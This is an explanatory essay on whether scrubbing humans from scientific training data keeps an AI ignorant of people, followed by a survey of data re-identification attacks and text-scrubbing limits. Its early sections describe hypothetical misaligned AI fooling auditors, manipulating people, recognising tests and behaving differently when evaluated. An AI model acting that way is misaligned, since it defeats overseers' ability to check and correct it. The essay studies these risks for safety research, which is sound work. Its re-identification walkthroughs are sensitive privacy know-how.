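# How much about humans and the world leaks through sanitized scientific training data

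## What is the proposal to hide humans and the world from an AI?

Modern AI systems learn from large collections of examples, called training data or, when the examples are text, a corpus. Much of that text is about people. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm, have suggested training a system on science and mathematics, with everything about humans and their world taken out. They hope the system would solve hard technical problems but know too little about people to deceive or manipulate them. Scrubbing, or sanitizing, means removing or rewriting the parts of a dataset that refer to a chosen subject. A capable system may still work out much of what was removed.

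A language model is a program with up to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training it receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable. Repeating this across a whole corpus leaves the parameters encoding whatever regularities helped with prediction, including grammar, facts and knowledge of people. For example, the next line of an apology or a grant application is easier to predict with some grasp of what the writer wanted. The model can therefore pick up knowledge of people without any engineer adding it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe a model's capabilities as a direct distillation of its corpus, which is why controlling the corpus looks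 like a way to control what the model can do. Scrubbing the corpus is meant to prevent the AI from forming a human model, meaning an internal ability to predict how people think and act.

### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called the idea STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from those fields, which limits what it can learn about humans and the world. They would also use transparency tools, which read what a neural network computes internally, to check that the model considers nothing beyond these problems. This inspection should catch whatever the model learned despite the restricted data. Hubinger expects such a model to be far less able to trick people than one with a detailed picture of human behaviour.

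He still has serious doubts. For every proposal, he asks whether a model that perfectly pursued its training objective would be safe (outer alignment) and whether training would produce a model that pursues that objective (inner alignment). STEM AI probably fails on outer alignment. He thinks the best possible solver of technical problems would tend to have goals that conflict with those of humans, even if it knew nothing about people, because resources such as extra computing power and raw materials are useful for almost any problem.

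Safety then depends on keeping such goals from arising in practice. But Hubinger notes that a model that considers only problems inside the sandbox could still design another model that considers things outside it. He suggests two possible fixes. Developers could try to prevent the network from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or they could make sure that any such search is myopic, meaning that the model picks its output by a fixed standard and disregards the output's consequences. Either fix might be easier if the network has no model of humans, since he thinks a network that models agents is more likely to become an agent itself.

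Hubinger thinks STEM AI could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, through work on protein folding and nanotechnology, along with cures for major illnesses. But he considers it a poor candidate if the main job of the first advanced AI is to help make the second one safe. STEM AI's safety comes from never considering humans, and aligning AI with human wishes is partly about humans. He warns that it could yield technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be aligned. A model that concentrated on whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, might avoid this problem, though he calls that prospect quite unclear.

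Large models for science already exist, though they were built for reasons other than safety. The Simons Foundation's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026) describes Polymathic AI, a team that builds them for problems from astrophysics to molecular biology. Shirley Ho, the project's leader, wanted an alternative to chatbots that learn from text, web images and videos because those "are not grounded in physical reality". Her argument is about usefulness, but it suggests that developers could have reasons besides safety to build STEM AI.

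### Human models, for and against

Hubinger's case for ignorance relies on an earlier essay, Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Its central argument is that human audits of an AI system are less independent when the system has a model of humans. Suppose a system designs a transit network for a new city, and people check its designs for made-up cities before they trust it with the real one. If the system has no human model, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it can predict human approval, it may have found a design that only looks good, and the people checking it will miss the difference where their judgment is weak. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as an increase in mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, between the system's outputs and the human judgment that audits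 them. They compare it to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

Keeping the system ignorant of humans would not completely solve this problem, because engineers who reject a strange design, fix the system and try again are also selecting for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection much weaker, because it happens once per round of debugging, whereas a system with a human model can optimize for approval all the time.

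They also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. If a flipped sign makes a system pursue the opposite of its intended goal, the damage is likely to be smaller when the goal concerns puzzles than when it concerns human values. A system that can predict which errors people make and which loopholes they overlook is, in their words, "very close to human manipulation in design space". A system that encodes human values also gives hostile outsiders something to threaten. More speculatively, a sufficiently detailed model of a person might have experiences that matter morally, and a system that predicts agents might come to contain agent-like parts with their own goals. They think the extra risk from such parts is small. The audit argument is the strongest of these, since it holds even for a system that has no intention of exploiting anyone.

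Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a system without a human model cannot fill in what a request leaves unsaid. People would have to specify each useful task exactly, in terms that don't depend on humans, and such specifications tend to omit things people care about. They add that even if a machine mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, it would still be unclear how to get from there to a good future.

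Keeping an AI ignorant of people also makes some kinds of oversight harder. Developers can train a system on results alone, such as whether a proof checks or a simulated bridge stands, and this feedback can reveal little about the people behind it. But several prominent safety plans have people judge the system's reasoning as well as its results, and those judgments reveal a great deal about the judges. A developer who wants an ignorant system can't use them, and may end up with a system whose way of reasoning developed by trial and error and makes little sense to anyone. Supporters of the proposal reply that ignorance makes a different kind of oversight easier, because inspectors can probably tell computations about physics from computations about people more reliably than they can tell harmless computations about people from manipulative ones. Much depends on how good transparency tools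 become and how capable the system is. A somewhat superhuman system that has never modelled people would have trouble planning a betrayal. A vastly more capable one, if it had goals of its own, would have reason to learn about whoever controls its resources, and might learn quickly.

The proposal assumes that developers can keep a system ignorant, which Christiano (2021) doubts in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He is concerned that an AI trained to answer questions could learn to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly. Such predictions can score as well in training as honest answers, and may be easier to learn. Hiding information about humans should make that shortcut harder. Christiano grants that an AI with no such information could not reuse an existing model of humans to produce its answers. But he thinks some leakage is inevitable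 in practice, because human artifacts show how their makers reason and which concepts come naturally to them. The training questions and their approved answers are also data about how humans see the world, and he thinks they are enough to infer it.

Christiano's broader objection is that the plan amounts to "security through obscurity", a defence that works only while the attacker doesn't know its details. Engineers prefer to rely on a secret key, which can be random and can be replaced if somebody steals it. Facts about humans are neither random nor replaceable, and each generation of models is better at inferring them. A corpus that kept one model ignorant would therefore offer little assurance about its successor. But Christiano says moderate leakage might be fine, though it would make him uncomfortable, and he could imagine returning to the idea if the alternatives failed. Much of the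 disagreement is therefore about how much information leaks, on what subject, and how capable a learner has to be to use it.

A more modest proposal keeps information about people in the training data and removes research on AI. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* argues that to fool its overseers, a misaligned model would need to know that it is an AI model, that being detected would probably get it shut down, what behaviour humans expect of it, and how to tell a test from real use. The post proposes the blunt remedy of dropping the main web forums for alignment research and machine-learning preprints, which it roughly estimates would remove about 80% of the offending material. It answers the objection that future AI systems should help with alignment research by suggesting that developers train without this material, test the model for safety, and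 only then add the research under close watch. It concedes that a superintelligent AI might infer what was removed, but considers the precaution's drawbacks small enough to justify taking it anyway. In one test of a related idea, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that filtering out most discussion of AI cut a model's misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, while adding examples of well-behaved AI to unfiltered data cut them to 9%. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* instead proposes raising AI agents in a simulation that contains only selected knowledge, where they don't know that people outside are judging them.

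### The scrubbed corpus and five levels of leakage

As an example, consider a hypothetical "scrubbed corpus" of one million physics, chemistry and biology papers with all references to people, places, institutions and dates removed. This means removing author names, affiliations, acknowledgements and funding statements, as well as names inside technical terms, so the Schrödinger equation needs a new label. Studies of human patients are also removed, but studies of mice and yeast stay, along with the measurements and the reasoning. A new model, starting from random parameters, then learns from these papers alone. Hubinger's abstract problems would contain less information about humans and the world, but papers contain much of what scientists know.

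A leak is anything in the data that lets a learner raise its confidence in a true statement about humans or their world. By that definition a leak can be trivial, so it helps to ask how much the learner ends up knowing. Five levels of leakage cover the range:

1. Something outside made the data. The learner treats the papers as products of some process beyond the molecules and stars that they describe.
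2. The makers are many agents with purposes. Papers differ in style, dispute one another's results and try to convince a reader.
3. The makers have a particular planet and particular bodies. The learner can estimate things like the gravity they live under, the air they breathe and the substances that poison them.
4. The makers think and act in characteristic ways. A learner at this level has a human model and can predict what people notice, believe, want and get wrong.
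5. There are particular people and institutions, and the model has a situation of its own. The learner can infer that it is an AI system in training, that a certain company runs it, and that tests come before release.

The numbers run from general to specific knowledge, but a learner doesn't have to acquire it in that order. For example, measurements could reveal the planet's gravity long before anything revealed how many authors there were.

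Levels 1 and 2 give an AI little power by themselves. They matter mainly if the AI has goals of its own, because they would give it a reason to look for more information, and perhaps enough general understanding of agents to try to crudely influence whoever reads its output. Level 3 matters for physical harm, because a chemistry model that has worked out what human bodies are like is much closer to designing a poison for them. Kumar and Garrabrant's worries about audits and manipulation belong to level 4.

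It is not obvious how much of level 4 a manipulator needs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems reliably out-persuaded expert humans who had chosen their own issues, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000 bonuses. The AI's advantage seems to have come from delivering more information quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. Evidence on tailoring a message to its recipient is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages that matched a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects. A system might therefore persuade people well without a close understanding of each person. But the language models in these experiments had learned from human text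 and already had a working knowledge of what people accept as a reason. Such experiments compare more knowledge of people with less, so they reveal little about a system that has none.

Level 5 matters most for deception under test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, note that leading language models can often recognize when they are being evaluated, which undermines the results if the models then behave differently than in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. A learner that had reached level 4 but not level 5 might predict people rather well without knowing that it was being tested. The proposal to remove only AI research tries to keep the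 learner at that stage.

### Routes of leakage

Information can get past the scrubbing by four routes: missed mentions, indirect traces, the selection of content, and later input from users.

Missed mentions are plain errors in the scrubbing. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that training datasets are so large that it is difficult to ensure all unwanted material has been removed. Small remainders can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned from English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French, and that users could still get some basic French out of it. Suppose that the scrubbed corpus contains a million papers of 200 sentences each, and that the scrubber overlooks a reference to people in one sentence out of every 10,000. The learner would then see 20,000 sentences that mention people.

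A scrubber that looks only for mentions of humans will miss indirect traces, which refer to nobody but still depend on who wrote the text. For example, a protocol that keeps a sample at "room temperature" suggests what temperature its writers find comfortable. English, which the scrubbing leaves in place, is also a human artifact of the kind Christiano had in mind.

The selection of papers in the whole collection also leaks information. Even if no single sentence revealed anything about humans, the learner would still see which questions somebody thought worth a paper. If thousands of papers deal with one bacterium and only a handful with its close relatives, the makers presumably have some stake in that bacterium. Kumar and Garrabrant make the same point about tasks, noting that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. To prevent leaks from both traces and selection,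 a developer would need something like the condition in *Side-channels*, that the training inputs be just as likely in a universe where quite different beings had built the AI. A million human research papers don't come close to meeting this condition, unlike games of Go that a program plays against itself.

Even if the corpus is clean, the finished model can learn about humans from its users. A chemist who asks for a compound that lowers blood pressure without causing drowsiness reveals that people have blood, sleep, and sometimes want to stay awake. Further training on graded answers would reveal what the graders approve of, which is level 4 information. Cleaner papers would not prevent this. The developer would have to limit what people may ask, for instance to problems in a formal language, which would make the model less useful.

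## Why has removing names so often failed to make records anonymous?

The scrubbed corpus relies on the same method that hospitals, companies and governments have long used to protect privacy, which is to delete names and other obvious identifiers from records before releasing them. Researchers have repeatedly worked out whom such records describe, which is called re-identification. Their attacks provide the longest track record of what happens when one party removes information from a dataset and another tries to recover it.

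### Linkage attacks

Most re-identifications work by linkage, which means joining the nameless records to a second source that has names. The attack has four steps:

1. An organization releases records without names. A hospital record, for example, might still give the patient's ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and sex next to the diagnosis.
2. The attacker picks out quasi-identifiers, attributes that are not names but help to single a person out.
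3. The attacker finds another dataset that contains the same attributes along with names, such as a list of voters.
4. The attacker looks for a combination of attributes that occurs exactly once in each dataset. The name in one then probably belongs to the diagnosis in the other.

Auxiliary information, which is anything the attacker knows from outside the released data, is often cheap. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 people. At the time, 44 US states had laws requiring the collection of hospital data, which often included ZIP code, birth date and sex as well.

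Attributes that seem harmless individually can identify a person when combined. Sweeney gives the example of Hampshire, Illinois, where the census counted only two black women. A medical record that listed a patient's race, sex and ZIP code would narrow a black woman there to two candidates, and a birth date would almost certainly identify which one she was.

### The arithmetic of singling someone out

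Each bit of information can halve the number of candidates, so singling out one of 330 million Americans takes log₂(330,000,000), or about 28.3 bits. A ZIP code would supply about 15 bits if all of the roughly 33,000 ZIP codes had the same number of residents. A birth date has around 30,000 possible values and supplies about 15 more, and sex adds 1. Together, the three attributes supply up to 31 bits, or about two billion combinations for 330 million people.

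In practice they supply less, because people are unevenly distributed. Learning that somebody lives in a ZIP code with 500 residents provides 19 bits, but most people live in much larger ones, and a ZIP code with 35,000 residents provides only 13. Ages are unevenly distributed too. *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts the total for the three attributes at 29.7 bits, still slightly more than the attacker needs.

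But even when there are more combinations than people, some people can share one, for the same reason that two children in a school class often share a birthday. If 330 million people each got a random one of 2³¹ equally likely combinations, about one in seven would share theirs with somebody else.

The most famous number in the field is Sweeney's estimate, from the 1990 census, that the combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex was likely to be unique for 87% of Americans. Golle (2006) repeated the exercise in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He wrote that he couldn't explain the difference because he lacked details of Sweeney's method, though he suspected the 1990 census data were too coarse at the ZIP code level.

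Sweeney's counting rule probably explains much of the gap between her estimate and Golle's. She divided the residents of each ZIP code into age groups and compared the size of each group with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For people aged 19 to 24, there are 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, she counted all of them as likely to be unique, and if it had more, she counted none. But if exactly 4,380 people were spread at random over 4,380 combinations, only about 37% would have one to themselves. Golle's estimate of 63% is better because he calculated how many people should have a unique combination. If n people in a ZIP code share a sex and a year of birth, each has a probability of (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹ of sharing a birthday with none of the others.

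Golle also found that the risk depends heavily on knowing the exact date of birth. The share of people who are unique falls from 63% to 4.2% with only the month and year, and to 0.2% with only the year.

### Governor Weld's hospital record

Sweeney's best-known target was William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. In the 1990s the state's Group Insurance Commission gave researchers hospital data on state employees, and Weld assured the public that deleting identifiers had protected patients' privacy. Sweeney, then a graduate student, looked for his record. According to the law professor Paul Ohm, six people on the Cambridge voter list shared Weld's birth date, and three of them were men. Only one of those men lived in Weld's ZIP code, which let Sweeney identify the governor's health records, and she sent them to his office.

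*The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) argues that the voter list could not have established the match. The list covered only 55% of Cambridge's roughly 99,000 residents, so an unlisted man might have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code. By Golle's formula, the probability that none of the other 173 had Weld's birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or 62%. More generally, attackers hardly ever have a complete list of the people a record could describe, a problem Barth-Jones calls "the myth of the perfect population register."

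An attacker can also be right by luck, since a guess between two people who fit a record is correct half the time. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, took this into account and estimated a 58% probability that Weld was unique and a 77% probability that Sweeney had the right record. If the hospital data had also shown that Weld had five children, the 77% would have risen to 99.8%.

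Barth-Jones adds that Sweeney hardly needed the voter list. Weld had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony on May 18, 1996. Television stations showed the collapse repeatedly, and newspapers reported which hospital he went to, some of the tests he had, and that he left the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. Anyone could have looked for a record with those details. Barth-Jones argues that this publicity makes Weld unusual, since an attacker would seldom know that a randomly chosen person was in the data. He is right that we can learn little about the average patient from the case. But it still gives us reason to doubt that removing identifiers is enough, because an attacker could have found Weld's record from the news even if the insurer had deleted his birth date and ZIP code.

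*Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that Sweeney and her team later examined 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which collects DNA data. About 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of them, or 42%. Most of the 579 therefore stayed unnamed, as Barth-Jones would expect, but the project confirmed that 97% of the names the team found were correct, allowing for nicknames.

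### Searches and film ratings

Removing birth dates and ZIP codes would stop the attack with a voter list, but it doesn't protect records whose ordinary contents identify people. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) notes that one of the most heavily reported cases involved AOL, an internet provider. In 2006, AOL published the web searches of more than half a million customers, with a number in place of each customer's name. The number linked each customer's searches, and people search for their own towns, relatives and illnesses. Reporters at the *New York Times* traced one set to a woman in Georgia who had searched for services in her town and for several people with her surname.

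Film ratings seem much less revealing than a search history. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a $1 million contest to improve its recommendations. Netflix kept only the ratings and their dates. It told contestants that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify their own records, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data.

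Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that a few film ratings can identify a person's record even after names are removed. Their algorithm starts with a few films that the attacker believes the target has rated, with approximate ratings and dates, and scores every record in the dataset by how well it matches. A match on an obscure film counts for more than a match on a blockbuster, since fewer people have seen it. A rating or date that is nearly right still counts for most of a full match, and one that is completely wrong lowers the true record's score without ruling it out. The algorithm selects the record with the highest score only if it leads the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations. Otherwise it returns no match, which reduces the risk of picking the wrong person when the target isn't in the dataset.

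"Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets" tested how much an attacker needs to know to find a person's record in Netflix's published film ratings, using facts taken from the records themselves with errors added. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even when two of the eight were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. Without any dates, an attacker who was right about six out of eight films outside the 500 most popular, which a chat with a colleague might reveal, could still single out 84%.

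These percentages describe what an attacker could do with the right facts. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the attack with real public ratings from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). They tested only a few dozen IMDb users, to respect the site's terms of use, and found two in the Netflix data. The matching records were 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the runners-up, while the gap for nearly all the other users was no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the matches independently, but gaps that large are very unlikely to be coincidence. One user's private Netflix ratings showed strong opinions on political documentaries and religious films that his public ratings did not reveal. The IMDb test doesn't show what fraction of subscribers an attacker could name in practice, because that depends on how many of them reveal their tastes elsewhere.

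### Why detailed records resist anonymization

Netflix's data are high-dimensional, with many attributes per record, one for each film. They are also sparse, because each subscriber has rated only a tiny fraction of the films, and hardly any two have rated similar sets. Narayanan and Shmatikov measured the overlap between two subscribers by dividing the number of films both had rated by the number at least one had rated. Most subscribers did not have an overlap of more than one half with anyone else in the dataset.

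In such data, a few weak clues are enough to single out a person's record. Suppose a wrong record matches each fact about the target with probability q, and the facts are independent. It matches all m facts with probability qᵐ, so in a dataset of N records the attacker should expect about N × qᵐ wrong matches. With Netflix's 480,189 records and q = 0.1, eight facts reduce that number to about 0.005. A dataset a thousand times as large would require only three more facts to reach the same number. Narayanan and Shmatikov prove a more general version of this result, in which the number of facts needed grows with the logarithm of the number of records. Adding more people to a dataset therefore protects each of them much less than one might expect.

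One standard defence is k-anonymity. The publisher blurs quasi-identifiers, for instance by replacing birth dates with decades, or deletes them, until each combination fits at least k records. That can work when outsiders are likely to know only a few of the columns. But with film ratings, an attacker might know any of the columns, and different ones for different targets. The publisher would have to make whole rating histories alike, which would destroy the differences in taste that make the data useful.

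Deleting the obscure films doesn't solve the problem either, because although each has few ratings, together they make up most of the data. Random errors would have to be large to defeat an algorithm that tolerates mistakes, and errors that large would also spoil the data for predicting what people like. Netflix seems to have altered very little. When Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the published records of two acquaintances with their real histories, they found differences in 1 of 306 ratings for one and 5 of 229 for the other.

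The same problem arises with location data. De Montjoye and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied fifteen months of mobile-phone data on 1.5 million people. The data gave each person's hourly position to the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people. Someone could learn four such points about a colleague from a few dated photographs or social media posts.

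Making the data coarser helped surprisingly little. De Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness falls roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so data ten times as coarse would keep about four-fifths of its uniqueness. The figures vary by place. In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, four points singled out nearly 75% of phone users in Shenzhen, China, and more points raised the figure to only about 80%.

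### Incomplete data and fifteen attributes

Many publishers release only a sample of their records, partly so that nobody can be sure of a match. Rocher and colleagues illustrate this defence with an insurer that publishes 1,000 records out of 100,000. An employer finds exactly one record that matches an employee's birth date, sex, ZIP code and illness. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of the 99,000 customers it left out.

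Rocher and colleagues built a statistical model to test that reply. The model uses a sample to estimate how common each attribute is and how the attributes go together, for example how often people of a certain age are married. It then calculates the probability p that a random person has a given combination of attributes. In a population of n people, the probability that nobody else has that combination is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. If this probability is close to 1, the insurer's reply is implausible, however small the sample.

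They tested the model on 210 populations drawn from census and survey data. When fitted to a 1% sample, it was wrong on average about roughly 7% of the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique. Applied to census data from Massachusetts, it estimated that fifteen demographic attributes would make 99.98% of the state's people unique. That is less surprising than it sounds, because fifteen attributes that supplied two independent bits each would add up to 30 bits, more than enough to distinguish everyone in the country.

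The 99.98% is the share of people who are unique, which is an upper limit on what most attackers could achieve. An attacker would still have to know all fifteen attributes of the target, and the two sources would have to record them in the same way. These conditions are harder to meet than buying a voter list, but some companies are well placed to meet them. Rocher and colleagues mention that Experian, a data broker, sold access to a dataset without names that held 248 attributes for each of 120 million American households.

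### The dispute over de-identification

De-identification means altering records to make it less likely that anyone can tell whom they describe. Its defenders argue that the data in the famous attacks had not been properly de-identified. El Emam and colleagues looked for every published attack that had re-identified people, leaving out genetic data, and found fourteen. On average the attackers re-identified 26% of the records, although the studies were small and varied so much that the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5% to 48%. Only two of the fourteen were on data de-identified to an accepted standard, and one of those, on health data, re-identified about one record in 7,700.

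These standards come from HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Its Safe Harbor rule requires publishers to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, at least the last two digits of the ZIP code, and every part of a date except the year. Alternatively, a statistician can certify that the risk of re-identification is very small. Golle found that year of birth, even when combined with a full ZIP code, is enough to single out just 0.2% of people, which is why Safe Harbor would stop an attack with a voter list. *Risks to Patient Privacy* notes that most US states follow some version of Safe Harbor when they share hospital records.

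This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the Weld case as proof that de-identification never works, but one resistant dataset is not much evidence that it does. El Emam and colleagues call the evidence insufficient for a conclusion about de-identification methods. They point out that attackers may not bother with well-protected data, that failed attacks are less likely to be published, and that criminals have reason to keep quiet about successful ones. Their search also ended in October 2010, before language models could be used to find personal clues in free text and before researchers had reconstructed individual records from published statistics on a large scale. In a *Correction* (2015), El Emam, Jonker and colleagues disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all four did paid or unpaid consulting on de-identification.

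 That is a reason to check their reasoning carefully, though it doesn't change the numbers.

Narayanan and Felten argued in a 2014 paper, *No silver bullet: de-identification still doesn't work*, that removing identifiers doesn't reliably make records anonymous. Narayanan and Shmatikov had already explained the main difficulty. A standard like Safe Harbor divides attributes into those that identify people and those that don't, but which attributes identify someone depends on what the attacker knows about that person. A publisher can't find this out in advance, and it can't take the data back when new auxiliary information appears years later. Once an attacker has linked a person to a detailed record, that record can also help unmask the person's later pseudonyms.

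The evidence also favours the critics of de-identification on whether a dataset's size protects the people in it. El Emam had estimated that four points would single out only 1% of people in a location dataset of about 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested his method on real data from a million people. From a sample of 200,000, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the true figure was about 70%. The paper shows that the method always gives the lowest possible estimate, because it assumes that everybody who isn't unique has exactly one perfect double. The paper's own model suggests that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. That figure is an extrapolation, and the lower bound proved under mild assumptions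 is only 22% for four points, though it rises to 87% for five.

More recent work on health data puts less weight on making records anonymous and more on controlling who can use them. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* still relies on El Emam and colleagues' finding that properly de-identified health data have rarely been attacked successfully. But it mainly recommends keeping the data in a secure environment, where approved researchers can analyse them but cannot bring in a second dataset with names. Rocher and colleagues likewise object chiefly to what they call the "release-and-forget model", in which a publisher strips the identifiers and then gives up control. There is now a fair amount of agreement that removing names does not make detailed records about individuals safe to publish. It is still unclear how much protection careful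 de-identification adds when access is also restricted.

Privacy researchers still learn from past attacks. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* draws on publications from 2000 to November 2024 to collect as many risk factors as possible, with a preference for verified attacks. Safe Harbor grew out of the Weld case in much the same way. Such lists are useful against attacks that resemble earlier ones, but defenders removed only the identifiers they could think of, and attackers used others. The Massachusetts insurer hadn't thought of birth dates as identifiers, and Netflix hadn't thought of film ratings.

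## Can free text be scrubbed against a reader that reasons?

Under Safe Harbor, a hospital deletes specified columns from a table. In free text, such as a scientific paper or a forum post, a reference to a person or place can appear in any sentence and in almost any wording, so a scrubber has to find it before removing it. Even if the scrubber removed every reference, a language model may be able to infer the missing information from the text that remains.

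### How scrubbers work

The simplest scrubbers use word lists and patterns. A short rule can find nearly all email addresses because they have a similar form, and a list of employees can catch names. Lists can remove too little or too much. *RAGAL* (2026) describes an assistant that answers technical questions at a government agency by searching old support tickets. Its developers masked identifiers in the tickets with patterns and a list of 417 usernames, and found no remaining matches for the targeted patterns. The assistant still output a technician's full name in response to a later test question. The list also contained two common Romanian words that looked like usernames, and the software masked them throughout the collection for eleven days, damaging about 3,000 passages before anyone noticed.

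A trained recognizer is a model that has learned from labelled examples which words name people, places or organizations. It uses the surrounding sentence, so it can find a name that isn't on any list and can often distinguish Jordan the person from Jordan the country. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, combines a recognizer with a generator of fake names. It gives each person the same fake name throughout a sample, because replacing "John Smith" with a bare label disrupts the text. By default, it leaves dates and places unchanged, since details such as the date of a contract are often part of the text's meaning.

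A language model can also rewrite the whole text. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a rewriter that cleans up people's requests before they go to a chatbot. The instructions cover employers, projects and datasets as well as personal names, and include disguising the writer's style where that is safe. A rewriter could turn "our yearly trip to the glacier" into "fieldwork", which no word list would do. But it could also change a measurement or drop a condition that the science depends on.

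### What 99% recall leaves behind

Recall is the share of mentions needing removal that a scrubber removes. Precision is the share of its removals that are correct. A developer can usually raise one by letting the other fall. For instance, deleting every word that might be a name raises recall but lowers precision.

Suppose that each of the million papers in the scrubbed corpus originally contained ten mentions of people, places, institutions or dates. A scrubber with 99% recall would remove 9.9 million of the ten million mentions and leave 100,000. If it missed mentions at random, about 96,000 papers (1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%) would still contain at least one. With 95% precision, it would also delete about 520,000 terms that it should have kept, perhaps including "kelvin" and "mercury".

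A learner that reads the whole corpus doesn't need every mention. If the papers named an institute 1,000 times, a scrubber with 99% recall would leave about ten of those mentions, and the chance that it left none would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. This assumes that the scrubber misses mentions at random, which scrubbers don't do. One that fails to recognize an unusual name will probably miss it repeatedly, so some names would disappear completely and others would survive many times. For the same reason, a second scrubber with 99% recall would probably leave more than the 1,000 mentions expected across the whole corpus if its errors were independent of the first one's.

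Existing tools are far from perfect even at removing personal details. *RedactionBench* (2026) gives OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model made for this purpose, a score of 0.58 on the benchmark's own measure. The task is hard partly because the same detail can be harmless in one document and sensitive in another. Figures from a quarterly report, for example, become sensitive if a heading marks them as an internal memo. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) measures both a scrubber's recall and how many ordinary business terms it keeps, since a tool could get perfect recall by deleting everything. The developer of a scrubbed corpus wouldn't have to judge what is sensitive, because every mention of people has to go, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a mention, including whether phrases like "we measured" and "domestic animals" do.

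### What developers do now

Current practice falls far short of what the proposal would require. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that the company Reflection trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 24% of them from STEM subjects. Reflection scrubbed sensitive personal information from all the data for pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, but the passage on this scrubbing gives no method or error rate. The report does give a figure for cleaning up scanned documents, where a filter for blank pages had a recall of 96.5%, meaning it missed about one blank page in 29. Blank pages are presumably easier to recognize than references to people.

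The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes replacing mainly email addresses and numbers such as phone numbers with placeholders, and checking the rules for false positives. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-language model for phones, limits scrubbing to email addresses, phone numbers, bank account numbers and credit card numbers, because patterns can detect these reliably. Such rules make a chatbot less likely to reveal somebody's phone number, but they don't keep the model from learning about people, and their developers never meant them to.

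### Personal details from ordinary posts

Even a scrubber with perfect recall would remove only what people state explicitly. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first large demonstration that language models can infer much of the rest from ordinary posts. In one example, a comment describes waiting at a nasty intersection for a "hook turn". It names no place, but GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

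Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. They read each user's comments and labelled up to eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess agreed with 85.5% of the labels they were reasonably sure of, and one of its top three guesses agreed with 95.2%. It did best on sex, at 97.8%, and worst on income, at 62.5%. Unlike the model, the labellers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for hard cases. But their labels were still inferences that the users never confirmed, so the 85.5% measures agreement with careful human readers.

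The researchers then ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool, set to remove the places, people, organizations, dates, ages and numbers it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high for text with the place names taken out. The tool helped most where the writer had stated the answer outright. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the attributes that the labellers rated easiest, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% on those of medium difficulty. For the hardest attributes the drop was under 8 points, but the percentages match 9 and 8 correct answers out of 13, which is too small a sample to show much.

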